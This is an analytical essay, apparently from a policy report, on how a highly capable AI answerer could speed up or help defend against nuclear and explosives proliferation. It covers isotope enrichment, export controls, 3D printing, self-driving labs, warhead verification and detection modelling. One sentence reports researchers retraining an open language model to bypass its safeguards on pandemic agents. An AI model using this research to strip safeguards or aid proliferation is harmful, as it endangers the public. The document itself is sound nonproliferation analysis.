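Armies want explosives that are powerful and hard to set off by accident, so a munitions designer would use a sensitivity predictor as a safety officer would, to look for low sensitivity, rather than reversing it. Glomsrud and two of his three colleagues work at Norway's defence research establishment, and their paper gives its purpose as safe production, transport, storage and destruction. That purpose is genuine, but the same predictions would also be useful for developing weapons. Reversing a filter matters more for predictors of explosive power, where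 the data are scarcest.

Developers can make a filter less useful for a reverse search by having it return only "pass" or "fail" instead of a score, though a patient user could still learn a lot by submitting many molecules. They should also avoid publishing the rejects, because someone looking for explosives could use candidates discarded for violent decomposition as leads. These measures help little when the predictor and its data are public.

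A superintelligent answerer could do the whole search privately and name only the electrolyte it chose, so its users would never see the rejected molecules. It might also calculate a new molecule's properties from basic physics, and then scarce data would no longer limit its predictions about explosives. Requests for those predictions deserve more caution than requests for a safe electrolyte, and requests for ways to make an explosive deserve more still. Governments already have effective explosives, so a slightly more powerful one would help them little. A small group usually lacks the means to make and handle such materials, so an answer that supplied those means would help it much more.

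### Lithium isotopes

Lithium connects battery research to nuclear weapons more directly. Fusion developers want lithium-6 for reactor blankets, and weapons programmes want it as thermonuclear fuel. The other natural isotope, lithium-7, absorbs very few neutrons, so many water-cooled reactors use it in a compound that limits corrosion, and some molten-salt designs need it in their salt.

*Electrochemical 6Li isotope enrichment*... (Carrillo, Ezazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an electrode material that takes up lithium-6 in preference to lithium-7. It works much like a battery electrode, letting lithium into tiny tunnels in a solid. Chemistry World describes the method as cheap and non-toxic, and as a way to avoid the huge amounts of mercury otherwise used in lithium separation. Sarbajit Banerjee, who led the study, told the magazine that fusion would need tonnes of lithium-6 a day and that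 he thought the method would be very competitive. It is still a laboratory result, and nobody has yet demonstrated it at an industrial scale.

Making a gram of tritium uses about two grams of lithium-6, so a large fusion plant that burns 400 grams of tritium a day would consume about 800 grams of lithium-6. It would take more than a thousand such plants to use a tonne a day. Demand on that scale in the next few decades would come mostly from filling the blankets of new plants.

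Some separation of lithium isotopes also happens in ordinary batteries. BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research, found that charging and discharging lithium-ion cells moved the heavier isotope towards one electrode and left the lighter one near the surface of the other. The pattern followed the cells' loss of capacity, so it could serve as a sign of ageing, but the effect is far from a practical source of separated lithium.

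Lithium-7 is about 17 percent heavier than lithium-6, whereas uranium-238 is little more than 1 percent heavier than uranium-235. A good method for separating lithium isotopes therefore offers little help with enriching uranium. Like tritium, lithium-6 matters most to a country that already has fission weapons. The existing thermonuclear powers have made it for decades, so a cheaper process would add little to what they can do.

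Governments still have civilian reasons to want lithium isotope separation, including that lithium-6 helps protect against plutonium breeding in a fusion blanket. Seeking only lithium-7 would not avoid the overlap with weapons, because a plant that purifies lithium-7 for reactors has to remove the lithium-6, which leaves its owner with both isotopes.

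## Advanced manufacturing and high-performance materials

Few buyers need lithium-6, so a large order for it stands out. Export-control lists also cover high-strength steel, carbon fibre and precision machine tools, which aircraft makers and many other manufacturers buy routinely. A weapons programme needs such goods to build its plants, especially those that enrich uranium. Through export controls, governments aim to deny it these goods or detect its attempts to buy them.

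### Why the lists cover ordinary goods

Anything that spins fast needs a material that is strong for its weight. A flywheel, for example, is a spinning ring that stores energy. A thin one with density ρ and rim speed v stretches itself with a stress of ρv², and it bursts once that stress exceeds the material's strength, σ. The most energy a kilogram of it can store is therefore

v²/2 = σ / (2ρ).

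The maximum energy a spinning ring can store per kilogram depends only on its strength divided by its density. Carbon-fibre composite has about a fifth of the density of steel, so a composite ring of equal strength could store about five times as much energy per kilogram. Centrifuge builders care about the same ratio because a gas centrifuge separates isotopes better the faster it spins. Missile designers do too, because they can use any weight saved on the casing for fuel or payload.

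A fast rotor can shake itself apart if it is slightly out of balance, so rotor makers also need very accurate machine tools, as do jet-engine makers.

Many entries on a control list set a limit, such as a minimum strength or accuracy, because officials cannot license every piece of steel. Exporters can usually trade goods below the limit freely. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) combines the lists of several groups of exporting states, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. "Catch-all" clauses also let governments control unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but officials then have to work out what the buyer intends.

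Control lists also need constant revision. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025), the latest European update changed the entries on nickel alloys for gas turbines and on powders of certain advanced alloys. Governments can be slow to adopt such changes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes* describes an American rule that implemented changes the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed in 2022, along with some from 2019.

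### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company linked to Urenco. According to The Dispatch (2021), he stole restricted centrifuge drawings there and later led Pakistan's effort to buy the parts and materials abroad, taking advantage of weak European and Japanese controls on dual-use equipment. Pakistan needed these purchases because its own industry could not make everything the drawings called for.

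Pakistan's procurement channels included embassies, front companies and buyers who lied about who would use the goods, according to a review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of *Nuclear Black Markets*, a dossier on the Khan network. The dossier mostly blames weak export controls and "the fatalism of Western suppliers", many of whom reasoned that if they refused an order, somebody else would take it. Henk Slebos, a Dutch supplier and lifelong friend of Khan's, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies. He may have exaggerated, but even 100 would be a lot for licensing offices to watch. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) described most of the network's central figures as prosperous businessmen who, out of greed, exploited gaps in the law and the ambiguity of dual-use goods.

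The network also sold centrifuge technology to other countries. In October 2003 authorities seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation*, a Dubai company received the parts from Malaysia and loaded them onto a German ship that was to travel via Italy. Malaysia's prime minister said that the company concerned could not make "any complete components" for nuclear weapons. Even if that is true, a factory can make a single metal part to order without knowing what machine it belongs to.

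Even if most states could build centrifuges without imports, as Kemp argues, export controls can help expose a government that buys abroad. For *Trick of the Trade* (2020), the American nonprofit C4ADS searched millions of trade records and identified 46 entities at high risk of buying illicitly for Pakistan's nuclear programme, in addition to more than 100 that governments had already listed. Trading patterns are grounds for suspicion, not proof, and 3D printing could reduce the trade that produces them.

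### The argument over 3D printing

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, whereas a conventional machine tool cuts it out of a larger block.

Volpe and Kroenig (2015), in *3-D Printing the Bomb?*, warned that 3-D printing could make nuclear weapons easier for states to build and harder for others to detect and stop. A supplier could send the design of a sensitive part as a file, and the recipient could print it at home instead of placing an order that others might detect. The file might also contain some of the skill that a machinist would otherwise have to learn. A hall of printers gives an inspector few clues, because the same machine can make a turbine bracket one day and a sensitive part the next, without special moulds.

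Kelley (2017), in *Is Three-dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?*, reported that some journalists and analysts had speculated that a printer could produce a complete bomb or centrifuge. The PRIF Blog, run by a German peace research institute, called both impossible with 2017 technology.

Nelson (2015), in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*, replied that existing controls already covered much of what a proliferator would need. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts exports of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that centrifuge makers use, including the powdered form for printers. Printed parts also needed extensive finishing, by methods that engineers were still developing, and it was difficult to match the properties of conventionally made steel. A printed part may therefore copy its drawing accurately and still behave differently from a forged or machined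 one. Kelley concluded that in most cases printing gives no advantage to a state or group trying to build a weapon in secret.

The parts engineers have made since then mostly support the sceptics. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *3D-printed steel capsules endure nuclear reactor testing* reports that two printed stainless-steel capsules came out intact after a month in a research reactor in 2025. The test was demanding because the capsules hold experimental samples and act as a pressure barrier. But they sit still, which is much easier on a metal part than spinning at high speed for years.

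Armed forces use 3D printing mainly for parts. *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists uses from tank repairs to engine components and whole drones. People interviewed for the primer said that printing could cut the wait for a part from months to days. The drawbacks are much the same as in 2015. Small differences in the machine, powder or process change the quality of a metal part and can leave defects that are hard to detect. Advanced printing also still needs experienced staff.

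Users accept these faults more readily when no crew is at risk. The US Defense Department has relaxed its requirements for printed drone components, and armed groups in Myanmar print small arms, munitions and some drone parts. This supports Nelson's view that conventional weapons were the more immediate danger. A drone may need to fly only once, whereas an enrichment plant needs many machines that run reliably for a long time.

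Countries that already have nuclear weapons are also investing in these methods. 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA, Sandia and Kansas City National Security Campus open CAMINO facility* describes an advanced-manufacturing centre that opened in February 2026. The Kansas City plant makes parts for American warheads. Staff at the Kansas City National Security Campus write in *Life in the fast lane* that a specialised part frequently takes months or years to plan, design, test and deliver. Even development-level parts, made for tests at Los Alamos in 2025, needed high-precision fabrication and inspection. A printer alone would not make a newcomer fast when an experienced plant with legal suppliers takes that long. Printing will probably help to maintain or improve existing arsenals before it helps anyone to build a first one.

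### When the export is a file or an answer

Nelson accepted that digital files were a serious problem, but she thought the problem went well beyond nuclear weapons. In 2013 the US State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit, to take down its files for printing handguns. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The group sued, partly on free-speech grounds, which *The Progressive* had also argued over its hydrogen-bomb article. The department then determined that such files fall under arms-export rules.

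Export law covers more than physical goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of technology includes technical data, such as blueprints and printer settings, and technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Emailing a file abroad can therefore be an illegal export, and Grand-Clément and Reinertsen mention a printing company that sent technical data to several countries without authorisation. But the guidance on such transfers is not binding, and countries interpret it differently. Companies cannot always tell how the rules treat a file on a cloud server. Experts at a UNIDIR (2026) meeting on the subject discussed how hard it is to collect evidence that would stand up in court.

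Export controls on goods work because a shipment has to pass through a place where an official can stop it, leaving the machine with its seller. A design file crosses the border unseen, and both sender and recipient can keep making copies, so no government can recover them all. Officials have therefore fallen back on controlling what is needed to use the file, chiefly the printer and its powder. In 2015 Nelson recommended controls on printers that fuse metal powder. *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Brockmann and Kelley, 2018) pointed out that most modern printers were still uncontrolled. In 2024 the United States began requiring export licences for metal printers that use lasers, electron beams or electric arcs, according to 3D Printing Industry, but the rule does not bring back printers that companies had already sold abroad.

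Advice from an AI would be even harder to control than a digital file. A file describes one part, and if the printed part cracks, the user has to work out why. An AI could diagnose the crack and rewrite the instructions for the user's equipment. Allison and Herzog expect language models and 3D printing together to help states make parts for fissile-material production without importing them. Speakers at the UNIDIR meeting thought AI was already lowering the skill needed for printing, though they warned against overstating what printers can do.

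The most damaging answer would explain how to get the performance of controlled goods out of uncontrolled ones. A control list can include only the materials and machines its drafters know about, so one such answer could make an entry useless even if nobody sold anything. Only the operator of the system giving the answer could ask, as a licensing officer would, who wanted it and why, though Khan's buyers lied when asked the same questions.

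Digital production can help inspectors because a printer can keep a record of everything it makes. Experts at the UNIDIR meeting suggested using auditable records to verify legitimate production. A government could show these records to the IAEA, but they would not cover undeclared printers.

### What autonomous laboratories have delivered

An AI might also invent the material itself. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the AI uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. These laboratories have produced less than *Materials Informatics* (2026), a review, suggests by calling them a key driver of faster materials discovery.

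The best-known example is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic compounds from powders. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a corrected result of 36 compounds out of 57 targets in 17 days, with four inconclusive. Critics had questioned whether A-Lab's software could reliably identify the products from X-ray patterns and pointed out that it neglected disorder in the arrangement of atoms, so people still had to determine what the robots had made.

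Some of the clearest successes involve light. Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, ran 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, which glow in pure colours. It tuned their brightness and colour at six target emission energies, then scaled up production thirtyfold. Sandia National Laboratories' *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control* reports that AI took about five hours to improve researchers' best result fourfold, using a technique they had expected to spend years refining.

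Batteries are another target. The platform in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) can make materials that air would spoil, which earlier self-driving laboratories could not. According to the study, it was built because AI can propose candidate materials far faster than ordinary laboratories can test them. *Beyond Structure* (2026) identifies a related "synthesizability gap" between predicting a useful structure and knowing how to make it, which also limits the search for new explosives. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the first generation of these laboratories had a narrow scope, depended on rules written by people, and used systems that worked poorly together.

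Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an "AI scientist"* describes a company that plans to use autonomous laboratories to look for superconductors, among other things. The funding shows that investors are hopeful, but it is not evidence of results.

These successes also suggest that self-driving laboratories may improve light-emitting and battery materials sooner than structural ones. A robot can measure the colour of a droplet in moments, but engineers who want to trust a new alloy or fibre have to make larger pieces and find out how they behave after months or years of strain, heat and corrosion.

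### A better solar cell and a stronger fibre

Suppose people asked the answerer for a better solar-cell material and for a fibre much stronger than today's carbon fibre.

The solar material would turn more sunlight into electricity. Strong sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, so raising a panel's efficiency from 22 to 30 percent would add about 80 watts per square metre. Armies could use the extra power at remote bases and on satellites. But it would not remove any obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, since even a hidden centrifuge plant needs little electricity.

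The fibre would make aircraft lighter, wind-turbine blades longer and hydrogen tanks safer, but it would also suit missile casings and centrifuge rotors. Weapons and the machines that make them need load-bearing materials, so a stronger or lighter structural material is dual-use by default. Materials that absorb sunlight are less likely to be dual-use because weapons need that property much less often.

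Marginal contribution distinguishes the two materials better than a yes-or-no dual-use label, since both could be called dual-use on the grounds that an army would buy them. The fibre also contributes less than it appears to for some states. The basic centrifuge in Kemp's history is a 1960s design, so a government starting from nothing does not need a record-breaking fibre to build one. A state with an advanced missile or enrichment industry could do more with the fibre.

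A government that cannot import export-controlled fibre could gain more from an answer explaining how to make fibre of that quality cheaply from ordinary ingredients than from one describing a stronger fibre that only a few firms could produce. The first answer would look less impressive, however, and a filter that screens for extreme properties might let it through.

The answerer could still help the wind-turbine company by aiming for low cost and resistance to wear, and keeping the fibre no stronger than the blades require. If only a very strong fibre would work, the answerer could give the method to a manufacturer that already makes controlled fibre under licence. Customers abroad would then receive spools of fibre, which customs officers could inspect, instead of instructions.

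## Defensive technologies an answerer could supply first

Selling spools of fibre instead of publishing the method slows the spread of a dangerous technique, but somebody else may still work it out. A superintelligent answerer could use the delay to help people build protection. Under Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, people should both hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce such threats.

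In a passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom says researchers should not work on laser isotope separation, biological weapons, or forms of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate. They should think twice before improving DNA synthesis machines, which have many good uses but would also help someone make a biological weapon. They should speed up technologies that monitor disease outbreaks or detect covert weapons programmes. Bostrom does not assume that anyone can stop a technology for good. Even if every possible invention arrives eventually, it is better for inspectors to learn how to find a laser enrichment plant before many countries can build one.

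The principle is useful only if people can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of the "tech tree" that shows where the dangerous technologies lie before anyone reaches them. A superintelligent answerer could probably draw a good one, but publishing it would show weapons programmes where to look. The answerer could instead use the map privately to decide which answers to give first.

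Nielsen objects that safety is close to a public good, so markets supply too little of it, and that Bostrom does not solve this problem. Nielsen is interested in taxes on technologies that harm bystanders, possibly including AI. The nuclear case fits his objection well because every power company would like cheaper enrichment, while only the IAEA and a few governments would buy a device that finds secret enrichment plants. An answerer that worked on questions in proportion to demand would therefore improve enrichment first.

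### Hidden plants and declared ones

A hidden centrifuge plant produces few detectable signs, so finding undeclared plants depends on combining weak clues. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the Earth every day, and thermal sensors can pick up heat from reactors and some enrichment plants. Allison and Herzog report early promise for AI that analyses thermal images, but automatic detection is still difficult because governments disguise their plants.

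Trade records can also help identify potentially high-risk traders. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), an NTI report based on interviews with 32 experts, describes a project that NTI and C4ADS ran in 2019 and 2020. Machine learning found 50 new leads in more than four million records. Automating data preparation saved hundreds of hours and identified twice as many potentially high-risk traders as earlier manual work.

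Shaw and colleagues also describe how Jeffrey Lewis's team at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, located a North Korean factory. A 2013 propaganda video showed workers assembling missile launch vehicles inside a building with unusual windows. The team built a computer model of the building with free software, then used defectors' accounts and satellite images to find two buildings with matching windows. An answerer could do this kind of work on a far larger scale, but it would still need recorded evidence, and this search began with a video that the government had chosen to release.

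At declared plants, inspectors mostly need better measurements. Instruments ten times as precise could cut the yearly uncertainty at a large reprocessing plant from ten significant quantities of plutonium to one. The IAEA is already applying machine learning to remote monitoring and experimenting with digital twins, which are detailed computer replicas of a plant. An answerer could also improve detectors that inspectors place outside a building, such as proposed antineutrino monitors for fusion plants. Very little of this work would help anyone make plutonium.

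The harder problem is getting both sides to trust the instrument. The plant's owner worries that it will collect secrets, and the inspector worries that the owner has tampered with it.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

This mutual distrust is strongest when inspectors examine a warhead. Past arms-control treaties limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors can count. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, negotiators have not yet dealt with verifying the warheads themselves, partly because inspection might expose classified information.

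The usual proposal for verifying warheads is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". The inspector has to trust that nobody rigged the device to show "pass". Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard to certify, and may leave everyone less confident in the result.

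*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) uses an idea from cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The protocol applies this to a host's claim that a test item it owns is identical to a reference item that both sides accept as a real warhead.

The inspector sends neutrons through an object to an array of detectors behind it. The raw counts would form a picture of the inside, which the host cannot allow. So the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of the reference item's picture. If the reference item would add nᵢ counts to detector i, the host preloads N − nᵢ. After the exposure, every detector should read

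(N − nᵢ) + nᵢ = N,

and the inspector sees a uniform blank. If the test item has a part missing or replaced, the detectors behind that part read too high or too low.

A dishonest host could preload the negative of a fake warhead instead. To catch this, the host must prepare two arrays, and the inspector chooses at random which one goes behind which item. An array that matches the fake gives the wrong result if it lands behind the reference item. The host has an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and so a 1 in 32 chance over five rounds. The slides of Glaser (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

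Neutron counts also vary randomly, by about the square root of N. In the simulations, N was 5,000, so the variation was about 71 counts, or 1.4 percent, which can hide smaller differences. The preloaded counts have to vary in the same random way, or the noise would reveal information about the warhead. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, so there are no electronics to rig. In the calculations, the method readily detected diverted material and revealed nothing about the warhead's design.

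Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues later tested the idea with real neutrons. They compared stand-in objects, but a test on actual warheads would need a government's consent. The protocol cannot show that the reference item is a genuine warhead. To reduce that risk, inspectors might pick the reference at random from deployed missiles, since a government has little reason to deploy duds.

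An answerer could look for loopholes in the protocol and design cheaper versions of it. Very capable AI also strengthens the case for zero-knowledge methods, because data that look harmless to a human inspector might let a superintelligent system reconstruct part of a warhead, whereas a uniform blank contains nothing to reconstruct. One expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed imagined extending the approach to an entire base, with wireless tags that confirm the warheads are in the declared area without revealing their exact positions.

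### Nuclear tests and the origin of material

Monitoring of nuclear tests is further advanced. The international organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty monitors vibrations in the ground and sound waves in the air and oceans, samples the air for radioactive particles, and uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. According to Allison and Herzog, it aims to detect a one-kiloton explosion at least 90 percent of the time.

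Smaller explosions are harder to pick out because earthquakes become roughly ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Analysts using a more sensitive network therefore have to rule out many more natural events, and an answerer could help by designing better ways to classify them. An answerer could not supply the on-site inspections that would settle a doubtful case, because those require the treaty to be in force.

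Officials also have to believe the results. American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether the traces came from a bomb or an accident. President Truman apparently still had doubts well after that year. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recounts the episode in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists report *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). A monitoring system whose conclusions can be explained to a sceptical president may be more useful than one that is slightly more sensitive.

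Nuclear forensics tries to identify where nuclear material came from by comparing its isotopes and impurities with samples of known origin. Governments that expect investigators to trace stolen or transferred material back to them have a reason to guard it. The method depends on reference samples, which governments are often reluctant to share. Shaw and colleagues warn that easier enrichment could undo recent progress in forensics. A new hidden plant would produce material that matches no existing samples, so withholding a cheap enrichment method would also protect forensics.

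### Replacing highly enriched uranium and treating radiation injury

Removing weapons-usable material from civilian sites is more reliable than detecting its theft. Some research reactors still run on highly enriched uranium. Converting one to low-enriched uranium usually means fitting more uranium into the same core volume to keep the same amount of uranium-235. Going from 93 percent enrichment to 19.75 percent takes about 4.7 times as much uranium. Many reactors have converted using existing fuels, but a few high-performance ones still lack a fuel that is dense enough and can survive in the core.

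An answerer could help develop that fuel without revealing much about weapons. The new fuel would usually fall just under the 20 percent enrichment limit, so the dispute about HALEU would apply to it, though it would still be much less useful to a thief than the fuel it replaced. The answerer might also find ways to produce neutrons and medical isotopes without a reactor, but these would need some care because a strong enough neutron source can breed plutonium.

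Treatments for radiation injury are among the least dangerous technologies an answerer could supply. Radiation kills the bone-marrow cells that make blood, and drugs developed for cancer patients can help the marrow recover if doctors give them early. Damage to the gut is harder to treat. Researchers cannot irradiate healthy people in a trial, so they depend on animal experiments and the records of rare accidents. Unlike most nuclear defences, better drugs would have a market, because they could also protect patients during radiotherapy. They would not treat blast injuries or burns from a nuclear explosion.

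### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog have modelled the race between detecting weapons programmes and concealing them. They give each side an invented score. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, reflecting a general view that detectors are well ahead. Concealment, which covers everything that makes a secret programme easier, then improves smoothly along an S-shaped curve:

C(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

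where t is the time in years, g is the growth rate and 120 is the ceiling.

Detection improves in steps because governments have tended to act after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol. In the ordinary scenarios, detection rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In a crash programme, it rises by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

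The gap between the detection and concealment scores determines the chance of catching a secret attempt. Under the ordinary formula, that chance is about 98 percent when detection leads by 10 points, 55 percent when the scores are level and 12 percent when concealment leads by 10. It never falls below 10 percent. Allison and Herzog assume an average of one attempt every twenty years, equivalent to ten capable countries each with a half-percent chance of starting one each year. In some versions, attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead.

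The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. Concealment initially doubles about every three years under limited AI progress, every 25 months under disruptive progress and every 7 months under transformative progress.

| AI progress | Ordinary upgrades | Crash programme | Ordinary upgrades, opportunistic states | Crash programme, opportunistic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
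| Limited | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

These numbers are illustrative, and Allison and Herzog call their index a heuristic, not a prediction. The starting value of 20 for concealment doesn't come from a measurement. With limited AI progress, concealment overtakes detection after a little over six years if it starts at 20, and after about four if it starts at 30.

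The bottom row also follows largely from the ceilings. Concealment can reach 120, but the crash programme raises detection only to 82, so fast enough growth always leaves concealment ahead. This assumption would not hold if an answerer also improved detection quickly. Others doubt that AI will help newcomers so much. Austin Long of MIT, in another essay published by FAS, expects AI to speed up warhead design mainly in countries that have data from past tests, and to have little effect on who gets the bomb.

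Allison and Herzog recommend raising the minimum chance of detection, perhaps by sampling the environment more widely for radioactive traces. They say that raising it from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but this figure is doubtful. By their own formula, undetected attempts would fall from 90 to 85 percent of the total, a reduction of only about 6 percent. The recommendation may still be sound, because the model gives each attempt one chance of being caught, while a secret plant has to stay secret for years. With an independent 10 percent chance each year, inspectors would find it within five years about 41 percent of the time.

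The general argument for acting early still holds despite these problems. Allison and Herzog find that when concealment is improving quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. In the transformative scenarios, they expect more from restricting the technologies that help proliferators and from reducing countries' desire for weapons.

### Defences that unsettle deterrence

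Missile defence can make a rival less secure. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to be able to retaliate. A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so the rival may suspect that the shield's owner is planning one and build more missiles. Tracking submarines raises the same problem, since countries hide missiles at sea so that some will survive. FAS's report warns that AI could find previously hidden weapons, and that a government afraid of losing them might feel pressure to use them first.

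Arms control and attack can depend on the same sensors. A satellite network that confirms a country has kept to its missile limit could also help someone target the missiles. But an inspector can act on month-old information about an enrichment plant, while an attacker hunting a mobile missile needs to know where it is now. An answerer could therefore reduce the overlap by favouring slower methods that find fixed plants over methods that track moving weapons. This would not remove the danger, because fixed plants can also be bombed, as Iran's were in June 2025. A country that expects such an attack may be less willing to let inspectors in.

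Work on better detection also reveals its limits. Inspectors need to know those limits to tell whether finding nothing means that nothing is there, but the same information could help someone hide a plant. The answerer could give it only to the inspectors and let the IAEA announce in general terms that its methods had improved, which would help deter cheating. The best methods would work even if the other side knew everything about them. The warhead protocol comes close because its protection against cheating depends on a random choice that the host cannot predict.

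### Slow adoption

An answerer could design a detector in an afternoon, but inspectors might take years to adopt it. Allison and Herzog wrote in 2025 that promising algorithms may go unused for years because of concerns about sovereignty and commercial secrecy, lengthy validation or bureaucratic inertia. Detector development is underfunded and usually custom work, whereas proliferators can use general-purpose technology that companies pay to improve. FAS's report, which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, found that testing and agreed norms for AI in nuclear work lag behind its uses. The specialists also said that policymakers often do not understand what current models can do, and that AI developers often do not understand nuclear operations.

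Some of this caution is sensible, because a false accusation of building a bomb could start a war. A worldwide search for a handful of secret plants would also raise mostly false alarms, as a filter for nuclear questions does. FAS lists verification support among the less risky uses of AI. But it wants tests designed for each use that cover the people as well as the software, and a new review before anyone uses a support tool for more sensitive work.

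An answerer could shorten the technical part of the delay by writing the validation tests, explaining its reasoning to inspectors, and designing instruments from simple parts that both sides can examine. It could not make a government admit inspectors or pay for equipment. Allison and Herzog propose an international initiative with prizes and joint prototypes, and suggest that volunteer countries try new tools before the IAEA adopts them everywhere.

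Slow adoption also means that describing a defence first may not be enough. If the answerer described a detector one day and a cheap enrichment method the next, the enrichment method might be in use long before the detector. The answerer would have to withhold the enrichment method until inspectors were using the detector. For laser enrichment, that means waiting at least until IAEA inspectors have learned to recognise a laser plant.

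## Which physical-science breakthroughs carry little weapons overlap

Withholding an enrichment method until inspectors have a detector makes sense only if people can tell the dangerous parts of science from the harmless ones. *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (Nielsen, 2023) imagines consulting an oracle that understands all possible science and technology, much like the superintelligent answerer. Nielsen thought it could help people make many wonderful things, but wondered what dangerous things it could also help them make. He has since argued that deep enough scientific help always carries some danger, whatever its subject.

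### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, wrote that "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", and Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, a talk given that January, developed the claim further. His argument has three premises:

1. Deep understanding of nature gives people control over it, which they can use for good or ill.
2. People cannot get the benefits without the understanding, so helpful discoveries bring dangerous ones with them.
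3. Limits on what an AI reveals will not last, so the dangerous discoveries will spread.

Nielsen's main example in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) is quantum mechanics, which helped produce semiconductors, modern materials and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could have had the other advances without the weapons. He quotes at length a similar argument from 1955 by John von Neumann, who worked on the American bomb. Von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs".

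The idea that control works in both directions comes most naturally from biology, where someone who learns to make a gene-therapy virus less harmful has also learned what makes it harmful, and could use that knowledge to make it more so. Nielsen concedes in a footnote that this does not directly fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction rather than on increasing something that was already there. He relies instead on a broader claim, that deep understanding underlies all its applications, good and bad. He says it is an empirical question whether such understanding tends to produce more good or more harm. He also called his claim empirical in a 2025 podcast with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on technology risks.

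If the question is empirical, the amount of overlap can differ between fields. A solar cell run in reverse emits light, which is useful for lamps but not for bombs. Quantum mechanics has been in textbooks for about a century, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. The theory was necessary for the bomb but left almost all the work to be done, and Nielsen names fissile material as the remaining bottleneck. His argument shows that deep physics is never entirely free of military uses, but not that a better solar cell and a better centrifuge are comparably dangerous.

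In most human research, benefits come only with understanding, because people usually have to understand something before they can build it. An answerer could do the understanding itself and hand over only the result, such as a recipe for a material, which conveys much less than the theory that predicted it. Physicists discovered the first high-temperature superconductor in 1986, and other laboratories soon made their own, but decades later theorists still disagreed about how these materials work. A result does show other researchers that something is possible and gives them a place to start. Regulators may also refuse to license a product that nobody can explain.

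Nielsen would probably reply that the theory would still be inside the AI, and that other people would want it. He thinks "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear target for a developer, whereas a list of safe truths depends on social agreement. Armies and open-source groups will disagree about which truths are safe. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

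That is a strong objection to relying on safeguards forever, but who gets the unguarded answer, and when, still matters. A virus design is dangerous in the hands of anyone with a laboratory, while a centrifuge design still needs a factory. Delays can also be long. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes how the United States pressed ASML, a Dutch company with a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks that copying ASML's technology might take well over a decade.

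Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues base their version of differential technology development on this kind of timing. They argue that governments can sometimes foresee a technology's effects well enough to delay it or bring forward a protective one, and that doing so can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether a good defence is possible and on whether others would discover the same thing independently, since withholding a result achieves little if other laboratories are about to publish it.

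### Five questions to ask of a breakthrough

If overlap comes in degrees, an answerer needs a way to estimate it. The five questions proposed below are based on the obstacles that have held weapons programmes back.

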